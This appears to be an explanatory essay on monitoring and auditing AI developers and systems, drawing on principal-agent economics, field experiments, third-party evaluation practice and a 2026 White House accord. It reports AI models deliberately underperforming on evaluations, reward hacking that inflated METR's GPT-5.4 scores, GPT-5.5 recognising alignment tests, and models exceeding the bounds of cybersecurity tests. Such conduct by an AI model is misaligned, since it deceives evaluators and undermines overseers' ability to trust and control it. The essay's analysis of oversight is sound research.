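# Monitoring delegated performance and the role of external auditors of AI

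## How monitoring makes delegated work accountable

Monitoring lets someone who has delegated a task find out what the other party is doing with it. Economists and scholars of public administration have studied how to monitor delegated work for decades, mostly through cases such as shareholders and managers, or legislatures and ministries. The same problem arises with artificial intelligence (AI), because the public depends on a small number of companies to build AI systems safely, those companies depend on their systems to behave as intended, and the systems can pass work on to other systems. One way to monitor this work is through external auditors, who come from outside the organisation they examine.

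In economics, a principal is the party who delegates a task and an agent is the party who carries it out. The agent may be a person, a company or an AI system. Computer scientists also use "agent" for an AI program that takes actions by itself, such as running code or sending messages, and such a program is an agent in the economic sense too whenever somebody has given it work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, defines delegation as a series of decisions that assign tasks, transfer authority and responsibility, set roles and boundaries, and establish trust between the parties.

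Three words for checking are easy to confuse:

- Monitoring is continuing observation of an agent's conduct or results while the agent works.
- An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, under conditions that the tester sets.
- An audit is a bounded examination of evidence against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion.

A company that reads its AI system's activity logs every day is monitoring the system. A company that tests the system on hacking exercises is evaluating it. An outside firm that spends six weeks checking whether the company kept its written safety promises, and reports a verdict, is auditing the company. Economists often use "monitoring" for all three.

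In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) complained that the term "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed a narrow definition. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a parliament, a court, a superior or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, such as fines, a forced resignation, a veto or a ruined public image. For Bovens, these consequences don't have to be imposed in every case, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

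Much of what companies describe as accountability fails this test. Publishing documents is not enough, because no particular forum has to scrutinise them. An audit is not enough by itself either. Bovens observes that many audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. They leave that to a parliament, which can press a minister, who can press the agency. An auditor of AI is in much the same position, and its report makes the developer accountable only if someone with power over the developer reads it and acts on it.

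Monitoring also differs from accountability in its timing. It can take place during the conduct it observes, whereas *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes accountability as basically coming after the fact. A principal who relies only on the later account may learn of damage only after it is done.

### From the public to a sub-agent

The chain of delegation starts with the public and runs to a frontier developer, a company that builds AI models at or near the current limit of capability. The public and the developer sign no contract. The public bears part of the risk, permits the company to operate and expects it to take precautions, and governments and courts act on the public's behalf. "Principal" is therefore a somewhat loose description of the public. Bovens's definition still applies, because a forum need not have delegated anything. Courts and professional associations,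 for example, hold people to account without being their principals.

A company responds to penalties because it can lose money and customers, and because its managers want to avoid testifying. It therefore considers the risk of a fine or a lost contract when it makes decisions. It can also choose what to disclose and hire good lawyers to defend that choice.

The developer in turn delegates to an AI system, which owns nothing that a court could take. A developer that finds a fault in a model can train the model further to correct it, remove some of the model's tools or permissions, or withdraw the model. These measures don't depend on the system caring what happens to it. Tomašev and colleagues describe several others of this kind. The delegator keeps the ability to switch to another agent halfway through a task. The agent keeps its access rights only while it meets set standards of trust,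 and "algorithmic circuit breakers" cancel its credentials along the whole chain when a detector flags suspicious behaviour.

Training works a little like an incentive, because the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others, but the reward itself can cause problems. Tomašev and colleagues describe reward misspecification, where designers give a system an imperfect objective, and reward hacking, where the system scores well by exploiting loopholes in that objective. They think most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but add in a footnote that researchers have seen frontier models in controlled settings deliberately underperform on evaluations and detect that they are being tested. An AI system can therefore depart from its principal's purpose without wanting money or leisure, the motives economists usually include in their models.

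Tomašev and colleagues also propose reputations and automatic penalties for AI agents. For instance, an agent that defaults on a task might have to cover the extra cost when the delegator auctions the task again. That money must belong to someone, presumably the person or firm operating the agent, so the penalty would deter them.

Ordinary users are also principals when they ask an AI system to book a trip or fix a program. They see less than the developer does and cannot retrain the system, but they can refuse it permissions or take their work elsewhere.

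The last link is between an AI system and another that it directs as a sub-agent. Suppose a user delegates to system A, which delegates to B, which gives part of the job to C. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference" from organisation theory, meaning the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. In a long chain of compliant systems, a slight misreading of what the user wanted can reach C because no system questions it. A may have no agreement with C, and B may keep C's identity private. B can at least limit the damage from a fault at C by giving C narrower permissions than its own.

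Bovens's definition of accountability fits AI systems awkwardly. A model can produce a text that explains what it did, and a developer can question it, but it is much less clear what it would mean for the model to "face consequences" in his sense. The company or person who put the system to work must therefore be the one to account for its work, using the system's records as evidence.

### What results leave hidden

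The economic theory of these relationships assumes that the agent's interests differ from the principal's and that the principal cannot see everything the agent does. The principal sees the result, which depends partly on the agent's conduct and partly on luck. Economists call this problem hidden action, or moral hazard. A lazy agent with good luck can deliver the same result as a diligent agent with bad luck, so a principal who rewards results alone will sometimes reward both equally.

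Delegation has costs beyond the agent's wage. Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) divides them into three parts. The principal spends money on monitoring. The agent spends money on bonding, which means reassuring the principal by, for example, accepting contractual limits or paying for an audit. The residual loss is the cost of whatever divergence remains between the agent's decisions and the principal's interests. More monitoring is worth buying only while it reduces the other two costs by more than it adds, so the best arrangement normally leaves some misconduct in place. Tomašev and colleagues point out that in critical work, the expense of rigorous monitoring may make an AI agent more expensive than a human.

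Jensen and Meckling also showed why an agent might want monitoring. Investors who expect a manager to waste money will pay less for shares in the firm, so a founder selling shares bears the cost of that expectation and gains by accepting monitoring that removes it. This incentive works when the people at risk set a price in advance. Members of the public whom an unsafe AI system might harm mostly do not set one, unless a government or an insurer does it for them.

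Bengt Holmström, in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), answered the question of which information a principal should use. Let a be the agent's hidden action, x the result, and y some further signal, such as a record of how the agent worked. For a principal who is neutral towards risk, the best payment s(x, y) satisfies

1 / u′(s(x, y)) = λ + μ · f_a(x, y | a) / f(x, y | a)

Here u′ is the extra satisfaction the agent gets from a little more money, f is the probability of observing x and y given the action, f_a is the rate at which that probability changes with the action, and λ and μ are positive constants. The signal y enters only through the ratio f_a / f. Under the informativeness principle, payment should not depend on y if that ratio depends on x alone, because y then adds no information about the action beyond what x provides. Otherwise, the principal gains by using y, even if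 it is noisy.

It matters most where serious failures are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer gets through a year without a major incident 99 percent of the time and a careless one 97 percent of the time. An observer who starts with even odds should, after a quiet year, put the chance that the developer was careful at 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.97), or about 50.5 percent. The quiet year was almost worthless as evidence. Now suppose that complete records of safety testing exist at 95 percent of careful developers and 30 percent of careless ones. Finding complete records moves even odds to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30), which is 76 percent. This is the basic reason for looking into how a developer works when nothing has yet gone wrong. (The result assumes that nobody forges the records. Nor does it cover the way that rewarding measured work can draw effort away from work nobody measures.)

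In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways the United States Congress oversees government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative to find and discourage violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups inspect decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and it steps in when somebody complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly preferred fire alarms, which take little of legislators' time and effort and direct their attention to things voters care about. They rejected critics' claim that Congress had neglected oversight.

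For AI, scheduled audits and routine log reviews are patrols, while incident reports, user complaints and employee warnings are alarms. An alarm works only if the person who encounters a problem can recognise it and has a way to report it. A customer can tell that a chatbot gave a rude answer but is unlikely to notice that the developer skipped half of its safety tests.

### When an audit deters

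A patrol discourages misconduct through what the agent expects to happen. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, traces the idea that the right mix of monitoring and punishment can control corruption back at least to a 1974 article by Gary Becker and George Stigler. A simple version needs four quantities. Let p be the probability that an audit takes place, d the chance that an audit detects the fault (well enough for a penalty to follow), F the penalty, and g the agent's gain from cutting corners. The expected penalty is p × d × F, and an agent who cares only about expected gains and losses will behave when

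p × d × F ≥ g

If the gain is 2 and the penalty is 10, in any unit of money, the product of p and d must be at least 0.2.

| Chance that an audit detects the fault (d) | Lowest audit probability that deters (p) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | none |

At d = 0.1 the formula gives an audit probability of 2, which is impossible. Even a certain audit carries an expected penalty of only 1, so the agent still gains by cheating. An audit's power to detect a fault matters as much as its frequency, and when d is below g / F (here 0.2), more frequent audits cannot make up for weak detection. The principal would have to double the penalty to 20 or pay for a better audit.

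Repeated audits help when the auditor examines something new on each visit. If each visit had an independent 10 percent chance of finding the fault, three visits would find it with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, which would be enough. But an auditor who rereads the same documents under the same restrictions will probably miss the same fault again.

Mistaken accusations weaken deterrence too. If an audit wrongly finds fault with a well-behaved agent with probability f, good behaviour no longer fully protects the agent, and the condition becomes p × (d − f) × F ≥ g. With d = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the required audit probability rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If audits find fault with careful and careless agents at the same rate, they deter nobody, no matter how many penalties they lead to.

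The model is crude. Real agents guess at p and d, and some refrain from cheating for reasons unrelated to penalties. F is also limited in practice, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and the harm from a severe AI accident could exceed that amount. The condition mostly does not apply between a developer and its AI model, since F has no obvious counterpart there. Detection is still essential in that relationship because a developer cannot correct a fault it has not found.

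### Roads in Java and schools in Rajasthan

Whether monitoring really changes conduct is an empirical question, and two field experiments in development economics give unusually clean answers.

Olken studied 608 villages in East and Central Java that were each about to surface a road under a national programme, with projects averaging about $8,900. Normally, a village had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. Olken randomly selected 283 of the villages, in groups of neighbouring villages, to face a certain audit. Officials there learned of the audit after the money was awarded but before construction began. The auditors would also read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

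To measure theft, Olken needed evidence that didn't come from the villages or the auditors. Engineers dug ten core samples in each finished road to estimate the quantities of sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Olken's team also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost when nobody steals. The "missing expenditure" is the gap between what a village claimed to have spent and what the road appeared to have cost.

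Missing expenditure on the roads was 27.7 percent in villages without the certain audit and 19.2 percent in villages with it. The difference is statistically borderline (p = 0.058, where p measures how easily chance could produce such a gap). When Olken includes culverts and other minor works, the difference is 9.1 points and the evidence is stronger (p = 0.034). In one specification, which compares villages only within the groups used for the lottery, the effect on roads alone falls to 4.8 points, which chance could explain, but the estimate that includes minor works barely changes, at 9.0 points. It seems likely that the audits reduced missing expenditure, but the size of the reduction is less certain.

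Villages that had already received one audit during construction did no better than villages still waiting for theirs. Olken infers that the threat of an audit improved performance, rather than any corrections the auditors ordered.

For anyone designing audits, the more interesting result is that 19.2 percent of expenditure was still missing when an audit was certain. The auditors' ratings did track the losses, since villages whose paperwork they rated one standard deviation better had 5.5 percentage points less missing money. They also reported at least one problem in 90 percent of villages, but these were nearly all procedural faults, such as an irregular tender (38 percent of villages) or incomplete receipts (17 percent), and seldom amounted to proof of theft. In the deterrence condition, p was therefore at its maximum, but d, the chance of detecting a fault well enough to punish it, stayed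 low. The size of the penalty seems to have mattered as well. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, estimated missing expenditure was only about 6 percent in audited villages. That comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because Olken did not assign elections at random.

Officials also adapted to the audits. The auditors did not check who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project head became 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road, compared with an average of 30 percent for all households. Olken cautiously interprets this as one form of corruption replacing another.

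The experiment included something close to fire alarms. In some villages the researchers distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in others they added anonymous comment forms. More villagers came and spoke, but overall missing expenditure barely changed. The invitations reduced missing wages, which workers had a personal reason to defend, but not missing materials, where everyone lost a little. The comment forms helped only when schools handed them out. When neighbourhood heads did so, the comments were more favourable but the money was still missing. So the alarms worked when people had a personal stake and could use a channel that the officials did not control.

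Olken tested a single round of audits, and warns that over several years villages might build relationships with auditors that make bribery easier. In a later experiment in Gujarat, India, changing how auditors earned their fees changed their reports. Olken's study also leaves open how much auditing is enough, since it compared only audit rates of 4 and 100 percent. He suggests that 25 or 50 percent might achieve most of the benefit at much lower cost. It also helped that engineers could dig into the roads, whereas auditors of AI companies rarely have an equally direct way to find out what they have missed.

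In the other experiment, the principal monitored teachers every day. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) studied single-teacher schools run by Seva Mandir, a non-governmental organisation in rural Rajasthan, where unannounced visits had found 44 percent of teachers absent. Teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools received a camera with a tamper-proof clock. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the day counted if the pictures were at least five hours apart and showed at least eight children. These teachers earned 500 rupees a month for up to ten counted days, and 50 more for each further day. Teachers in 56 comparison schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month and received the usual reminder that Seva Mandir could dismiss them for repeated absence, though it dismissed nobody.

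Over 30 months of unannounced visits, absence averaged 21 percent in the camera schools and 42 percent in the others. After a year, children's test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher in the camera schools. Teachers did not seem to compensate by doing less in class, since visitors found them teaching just as often when the school was open. The cameras were a decent but imperfect signal. In 1,337 cases with both a visit and photographs on the same day, the two agreed 80 percent of the time, and in about 4 percent the teacher had left between two valid pictures.

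Cameras and pay were introduced together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects directly. A group with cameras and flat pay would have isolated the effect of pay, but Duflo and colleagues write that this was not feasible. Instead, they compared attendance at the end of one month with attendance at the start of the next. A teacher who has worked only five days by late in the month will earn 500 rupees regardless of attendance on the remaining days, though the camera still records it. On the first day of the new month, attendance counts toward pay again. Attendance among these teachers jumped at that point, but not among teachers who had already passed ten days, so pay clearly affected attendance.

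To test whether the cameras had an effect of their own, the researchers built a statistical model of the camera teachers' decisions and set the bonus to zero. Their preferred version predicted 12.9 days of work a month, exactly the figure in the comparison schools, against about 17 days with the bonus. On that estimate, the bonus accounts for the whole difference and daily observation for none of it. But the result depends heavily on the choice of model. A simpler version, which treated all teachers as alike and each day's reasons for absence as unrelated to the previous day's, predicted 1.3 days. The abstract of the 2011 manuscript states that financial incentives alone can explain the difference between the groups. *Incentives Work*, the journal version (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012), reports the strong response to money in its abstract but omits that claim.

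The cameras were useful because Seva Mandir could not have paid teachers by the day without knowing who came. In Duflo and colleagues' study, observation seems to have worked because it had consequences, which fits Bovens's insistence on them. In Java the consequence was public embarrassment, and perhaps a lost election. Neither study involved a large technology company, where the work is far harder to verify than a teacher's presence in a room. The studies therefore support the general mechanism but provide little evidence about how large its effect would be for AI.

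### Watching an AI system at work

A principal can observe some things in an AI agent that no employer could observe in a teacher. Tomašev and colleagues set out the options in a proposed framework that draws on other people's research. They report no trial of the framework as a whole.

When a company asks an AI system to repair a security flaw in its software, it can most easily monitor the outcome by checking whether the repaired program passes its tests. This approach suits tasks that are easy to verify. Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing larger tasks until each piece is easy to verify, and making delegation conditional on this. Some work is hard to divide this way, such as their example of open-ended research, and the delegator then needs either a trusted agent or expensive human oversight.

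Monitoring the process means following the work as it happens, including which files the system opens, which commands it runs and what intermediate versions it produces. Tomašev and colleagues consider this essential for long or critical tasks and for those where the method matters as much as the result. For example, a program can pass every test because the system fixed the flaw or because it altered the tests. The final result may look the same in both cases, but the record of commands would differ.

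A delegator can also monitor the resources a system uses, which are easier to measure than other parts of its process. The delegator can track computing time, money and calls to outside services, and investigate further if the system exceeds its budget. An overrun is weak evidence of misconduct because precise budgets are hard to set for complex work, but a count of computing hours does not depend on the system's own explanation of what it was doing.

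Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and because reviewers can read it, it is the most tempting thing to monitor. Tomašev and colleagues class this as white-box monitoring, which gives access to the system's internals, whereas black-box monitoring covers only inputs, outputs and their direct effects. They also warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match its internal state. It is therefore closer to an account of the model's thinking than to a direct record of it. Written reasoning is useful, especially when it reveals a problem, but it is risky to rely on when it shows none.

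Tomašev and colleagues say the parties should agree on how often to check the work before it begins. Checks can be continuous, periodic or triggered by an event. The delegator can ask the system for status reports or watch for changes in a shared set of files, which is less intrusive but also less informative. Monitoring takes attention. A person can oversee only so many agents before tiring, and checking long reasoning traces is slow and makes errors easy to miss. For short, low-stakes tasks, monitoring may take more effort than the task is worth.

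Confidentiality is another obstacle, since the working records may contain personal data or trade secrets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods, including zero-knowledge proofs, that let an agent prove it ran an agreed computation correctly without revealing the data. Somebody still has to judge whether that computation was the right one to agree on.

When B passes work from A to a sub-agent C, the practical way for A to oversee C is attestation. B monitors C, writes a summary of C's performance (task completed, quality score, computing hours used), signs it cryptographically and sends it to A. The signature shows who wrote the summary and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that B checked C's work carefully. A is therefore monitoring B's ability to monitor C, and has to trust B's checks. Tomašev and colleagues propose having a trusted third party certify B's monitoring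 processes, though A then has to trust the certifier.

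## The case for developers checking themselves and inviting outsiders

People disagree about who should check AI systems. One approach leaves the main responsibility with the developer, which tests its own models, decides whether they are safe enough to release, and invites outsiders where it expects them to help. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier developers, describes how member companies do this. The group holds that outside assessments can complement but not replace a company's own safety work.

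The main reason for a developer to check its own model is that its staff know how they trained it, which tests it has already failed and what has changed since last month. They can also test the model during training, long before there is a finished version to give anyone else.

Outside audits may also be too slow to keep up with changes to models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. A six-week outside audit would take up more than a third of that interval, and the company might change the model again before the auditor reported.

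Confidentiality is another obstacle to outside testing. To repeat a developer's test exactly, an outsider may need trade secrets or software that the company cannot safely share, and some tests involve dangerous details about weapons. Outside tests can also go wrong. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests at two outside partners. Some of these tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure its underlying ability. These incidents don't show that models are always safer in their developer's hands, though. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* mentions disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, another frontier developer, that AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

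### From test results to a safety case

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically begin by testing whether a model is capable enough to contribute to severe harm, such as by substantially helping someone build a biological weapon. If it is, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

A company can set out its reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It contains a claim, the evidence for it, the assumptions behind it and the conditions under which it holds. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon, and its evidence is that the model did badly on questions about laboratory procedures. The evidence supports the claim only if those questions cover the steps that people trying to make such weapons get stuck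 on, the testers got the model to perform at its best, and the company releases the same model it tested. A reviewer looks for assumptions like these, especially unstated ones.

This format makes disagreements specific, because a critic can accept the test scores and still reject the assumption about laboratory questions. But the developer chooses the claim, gathers the evidence and writes the argument, so a safety case is a self-assessment until somebody else examines it. Even then, a reviewer who has only the written case can spot a bad inference much more easily than an omitted test result.

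As models improve, developers can also no longer rely on what a model cannot do to argue that it is safe. Gomez and colleagues note that recent models have crossed developers' own thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers of such models have to argue that their safeguards will work. But filters miss some harmful requests, attackers find new ways around them, and filters offer no protection against someone who steals the model itself. The argument therefore depends on access controls, activity logs and whether the people in charge would really stop a release, and testing the model reveals little about these.

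### An auditor who reports to the board

Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers could check themselves through an internal audit function, which is already standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Internal auditors usually work for the company but report to its board of directors rather than to the managers whose work they examine. They are supposed to have unrestricted access to internal information, which lets them check more deeply and continuously than most outsiders can. The head of the function proposes an audit plan based on the company's largest risks, and the board approves it.

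An audit can examine the model, the technical and organisational systems around it, or the way the company makes decisions:

| Level | What the auditor examines | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost and friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, validity of tests, reliability of filters | Quickly | High |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, response to incidents | Moderately | Medium |
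| Governance | Who can approve or stop a release, how warnings reach the board | Slowly | Low |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they affect how often audits are needed. A company that releases a model every 110 days brings out about three a year, so a single annual audit of its models would miss most of them. An annual audit of its decision-making would probably stay accurate for longer. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend different schedules for different subjects.

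They also compare ways to staff the function. An in-house team exposes fewer secrets than an outside contractor but looks less independent. They see advantages in combining an internal head of audit with external specialists, since the company can then give different people different levels of access.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which many frontier developers have signed, requires companies to assign responsibility for assessing how well they manage systemic risks and to give the results to their boards or equivalent bodies. Companies can choose who does the assessment. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance as a whole, or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Outside evaluators mostly tested particular models and safeguards, and paid little attention to the risks from companies'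 internal use of models before release.

A board can dismiss an executive or delay a product, so it has the power to impose consequences, which Bovens considered essential to accountability. Under this arrangement, managers would answer to the board, but the board would still answer mainly to the company's owners, and most of the people an unsafe model might harm are not owners.

### What invited outsiders do

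OpenAI invites outside assessors to validate its safety claims, protect against blind spots and build trust, as it explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three kinds of outside assessment: confirming the developer's assessment, testing the same safety claims by different methods, and supplying expertise or labour that the developer lacks.

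Outsiders can check an assessment by rerunning the developer's tests, which sometimes reveals a coding mistake or shows that a small change in wording changes the score. They can also review the method without running anything. A reviewer might notice that a hacking exercise measures puzzle-solving rather than the ability to attack real systems, but would miss errors that appear only when the test runs. Outsiders who bring their own methods can find problems the developer never thought to look for, and may try to break its safeguards as an attacker would. Outside specialists can also usefully supply extra expertise, but this adds little accountability because they are then helping to do the work rather than checking it.

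Developers choose when to bring in assessors and how thorough the assessment should be. The Frontier Model Forum thinks a targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far below any dangerous threshold. It concedes that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that their results are hard to compare without shared technical standards.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls for every evaluation report to state which claim the test supports. A test might estimate the most a model can do, compare two models under equal conditions, or measure how well safeguards withstand attack. Each purpose may need a different harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control software around the model. A harness that saves progress and retries failed steps may let a model finish a long task that it never completes with a simpler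 harness.

The budget matters just as much. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the budget in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a score as a lower bound and report the expected cost of each success. As a hypothetical example, if an attack worked in only 5 percent of attempts and each attempt cost $20, a success would cost $400 on average, which plenty of criminals could afford.

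Scores can also be too high. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete, at a set level of reliability, tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, and discounting those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove the ability under test. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 percent of these runs and none of the comparison runs, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

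Apollo could qualify its result only because OpenAI had shared the model's reasoning, which it has done with Apollo and METR since GPT-5. The case supports inviting outsiders, but it also shows how much they depend on what the developer gives them. OpenAI asks outsiders testing its models' capabilities to include at least one baseline run through Codex, its own coding tool, because a stripped-down setup could underestimate the model. This is sensible, though it gives the company some influence over the design of the test. The playbook leaves open how outsiders should test a model's tendency to misbehave, as opposed to its capabilities.

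### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" here is simply Trump's preferred name for AI. In the text that appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company commits to:

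1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack into systems;
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
4. designate an independent board committee to oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal and external reviewers.

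This is close to the internal audit arrangement that Gomez and colleagues describe, with an outside auditor added. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called the accord "a start", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord.

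The accord has no legal force, although Trump described it as "morally binding". It establishes no common auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires. She is right about this gap, though she runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules.

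In early October, Trump announced a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). By the middle of the month, the task force had told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The first dates for the accord itself came from a meeting with the six companies on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

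In *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, Faisal (2026) reports that nobody has set a date for finishing an audit and that there are no clear penalties for missing a deadline. He also reports that the task force officials following the companies' progress will communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry group.

On the deterrence condition, the accord makes it likely that each signatory will undergo some kind of audit, but it does much less to ensure that the audit would detect a fault or that a penalty would follow. However, the law firm Arnold & Porter observes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. A developer that ignored the accord might therefore find it harder to defend itself in court after an accident.

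### Why not require it by law?

The case for keeping these duties voluntary is mostly that it is too early to require them by law. Evaluation methods are changing quickly, and a legal requirement could lock in a weak one. OpenAI recalls that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, asking one question and judging the answer. A law that had prescribed such tests would now have companies measuring the wrong thing, since models can use tools and work through long tasks. Qualified assessors are also scarce. If every developer had to hire one immediately, some would probably end up with auditors who lacked the skill to examine their systems properly.

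Gomez and colleagues describe how competition between the United States and China pushes developers to move fast. They cite evidence that both governments expect to manage risks after they appear rather than restrict development in advance. To anyone who considers American leadership in AI a matter of national security, a mandatory audit that delays a release harms the country as well as the developer's sales.

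The argument about weak methods is persuasive against a law that prescribes particular tests, but much less so against one that requires an independent audit and leaves the method to professional judgement. The six companies have promised to arrange roughly that kind of audit anyway. A legal duty might also increase demand for auditors and so lead more people to become one. The accord's signatories agreed that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but they did not say how to tell when that time had come.

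The main objection to this approach is that the same company sets the safety threshold, decides whether a model meets it, and earns money from releasing the model. Defenders reply that internal auditors report to the board, that outsiders can repeat the tests or try their own, and that a serious accident would badly hurt the developer. Accepting an audit is also a form of bonding and may win over customers and investors who would otherwise stay away.

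This reply has some force, since outside evaluators have corrected flattering results, as METR did with GPT-5.4. But its strength depends on how freely the outsiders can choose what they examine. Desai describes how, without anyone lying, an evaluator can agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. In the Javanese villages Olken studied, corruption seems to have shifted into hiring, which the auditors did not check. A developer that negotiates the scope of its own audit knows in advance what the auditor will not check.

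## The case for testing behaviour from outside

Outsiders can test an AI system without asking its developer. Anyone with an ordinary account can send the system chosen inputs, record the outputs and publish the findings. Such a behaviour audit needs only black-box access because it judges the system by its responses alone. The developer cannot narrow the scope or edit the report, and may not know that the test is happening.

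Auditors have reason to test a system's behaviour because harm comes from what the system does, even when its developer meant well and documented it carefully. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) gives the example of an innocent person accused of a crime because software confidently misidentified a face in security footage.

Readers who doubt the auditor's result can also check it by sending the same inputs and comparing the outputs, whereas an auditor who has read a company's confidential files usually can't show them to anyone.

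Behaviour audits can also find faults that complaints would miss. If face software mislabels a woman, she knows about that one mistake, but not whether the software makes the same mistake with a third of the women who look like her.

Finally, many people can test a model from outside, and together they may find flaws that one invited team would miss. As with repeated audits, they help most when each looks somewhere new, so differences in language and background matter. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outside researchers found in released models. Some involved languages with little digital text, and others let customers remove a model's safeguards through the developer's own customisation service.

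### How a behaviour audit works

Suppose a city offers residents a chatbot that answers questions about housing benefit, and an auditor suspects that it serves Swahili speakers worse than English speakers. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

The auditor first chooses a population of inputs, here 500 questions of the kind residents ask, each with an answer that a benefits adviser has confirmed. This choice limits what the audit can show. If the questions are all easy, the auditor will learn little about hard cases.

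Next, the auditor varies only the language and holds everything else fixed. Each question is written in English and Swahili, and a second translator checks that both versions mean the same thing, so that a translation error isn't mistaken for a fault in the chatbot.

The auditor then sends all 1,000 questions in random order, each in a new conversation, and saves every answer with its date and the model's version. Because the order is random, an update halfway through would affect both languages about equally. Sending some questions twice is also useful, because chatbots often give different answers to the same question.

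| | Wrong in Swahili | Right in Swahili | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in English | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Right in English | 80 | 380 | 460 |
| Total | 110 | 390 | 500 |

The error rate is 8 percent in English and 22 percent in Swahili. The chatbot answered 80 questions correctly only in English and 10 correctly only in Swahili. If language made no difference, those 90 questions should split roughly 45 to 45, and chance would almost never produce a split as uneven as 80 to 10. The city could easily overlook the problem if it tracked only the average, because with 5 percent of questions arriving in Swahili, the overall error rate would be 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 22, or 8.7 percent.

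The auditor publishes the method and results, waits for the developer to respond, and tests again. The second test should include new questions, because a developer that has seen the first 500 could correct those answers and nothing else.

Sometimes an auditor has no right answer to compare a system's output with. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) examines gender and skin-tone bias in two image generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. In this type of audit, the auditor can ask for pictures of a person without specifying gender or skin tone, then count how often each gender and skin tone appears.

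### Gender Shades and its follow-up

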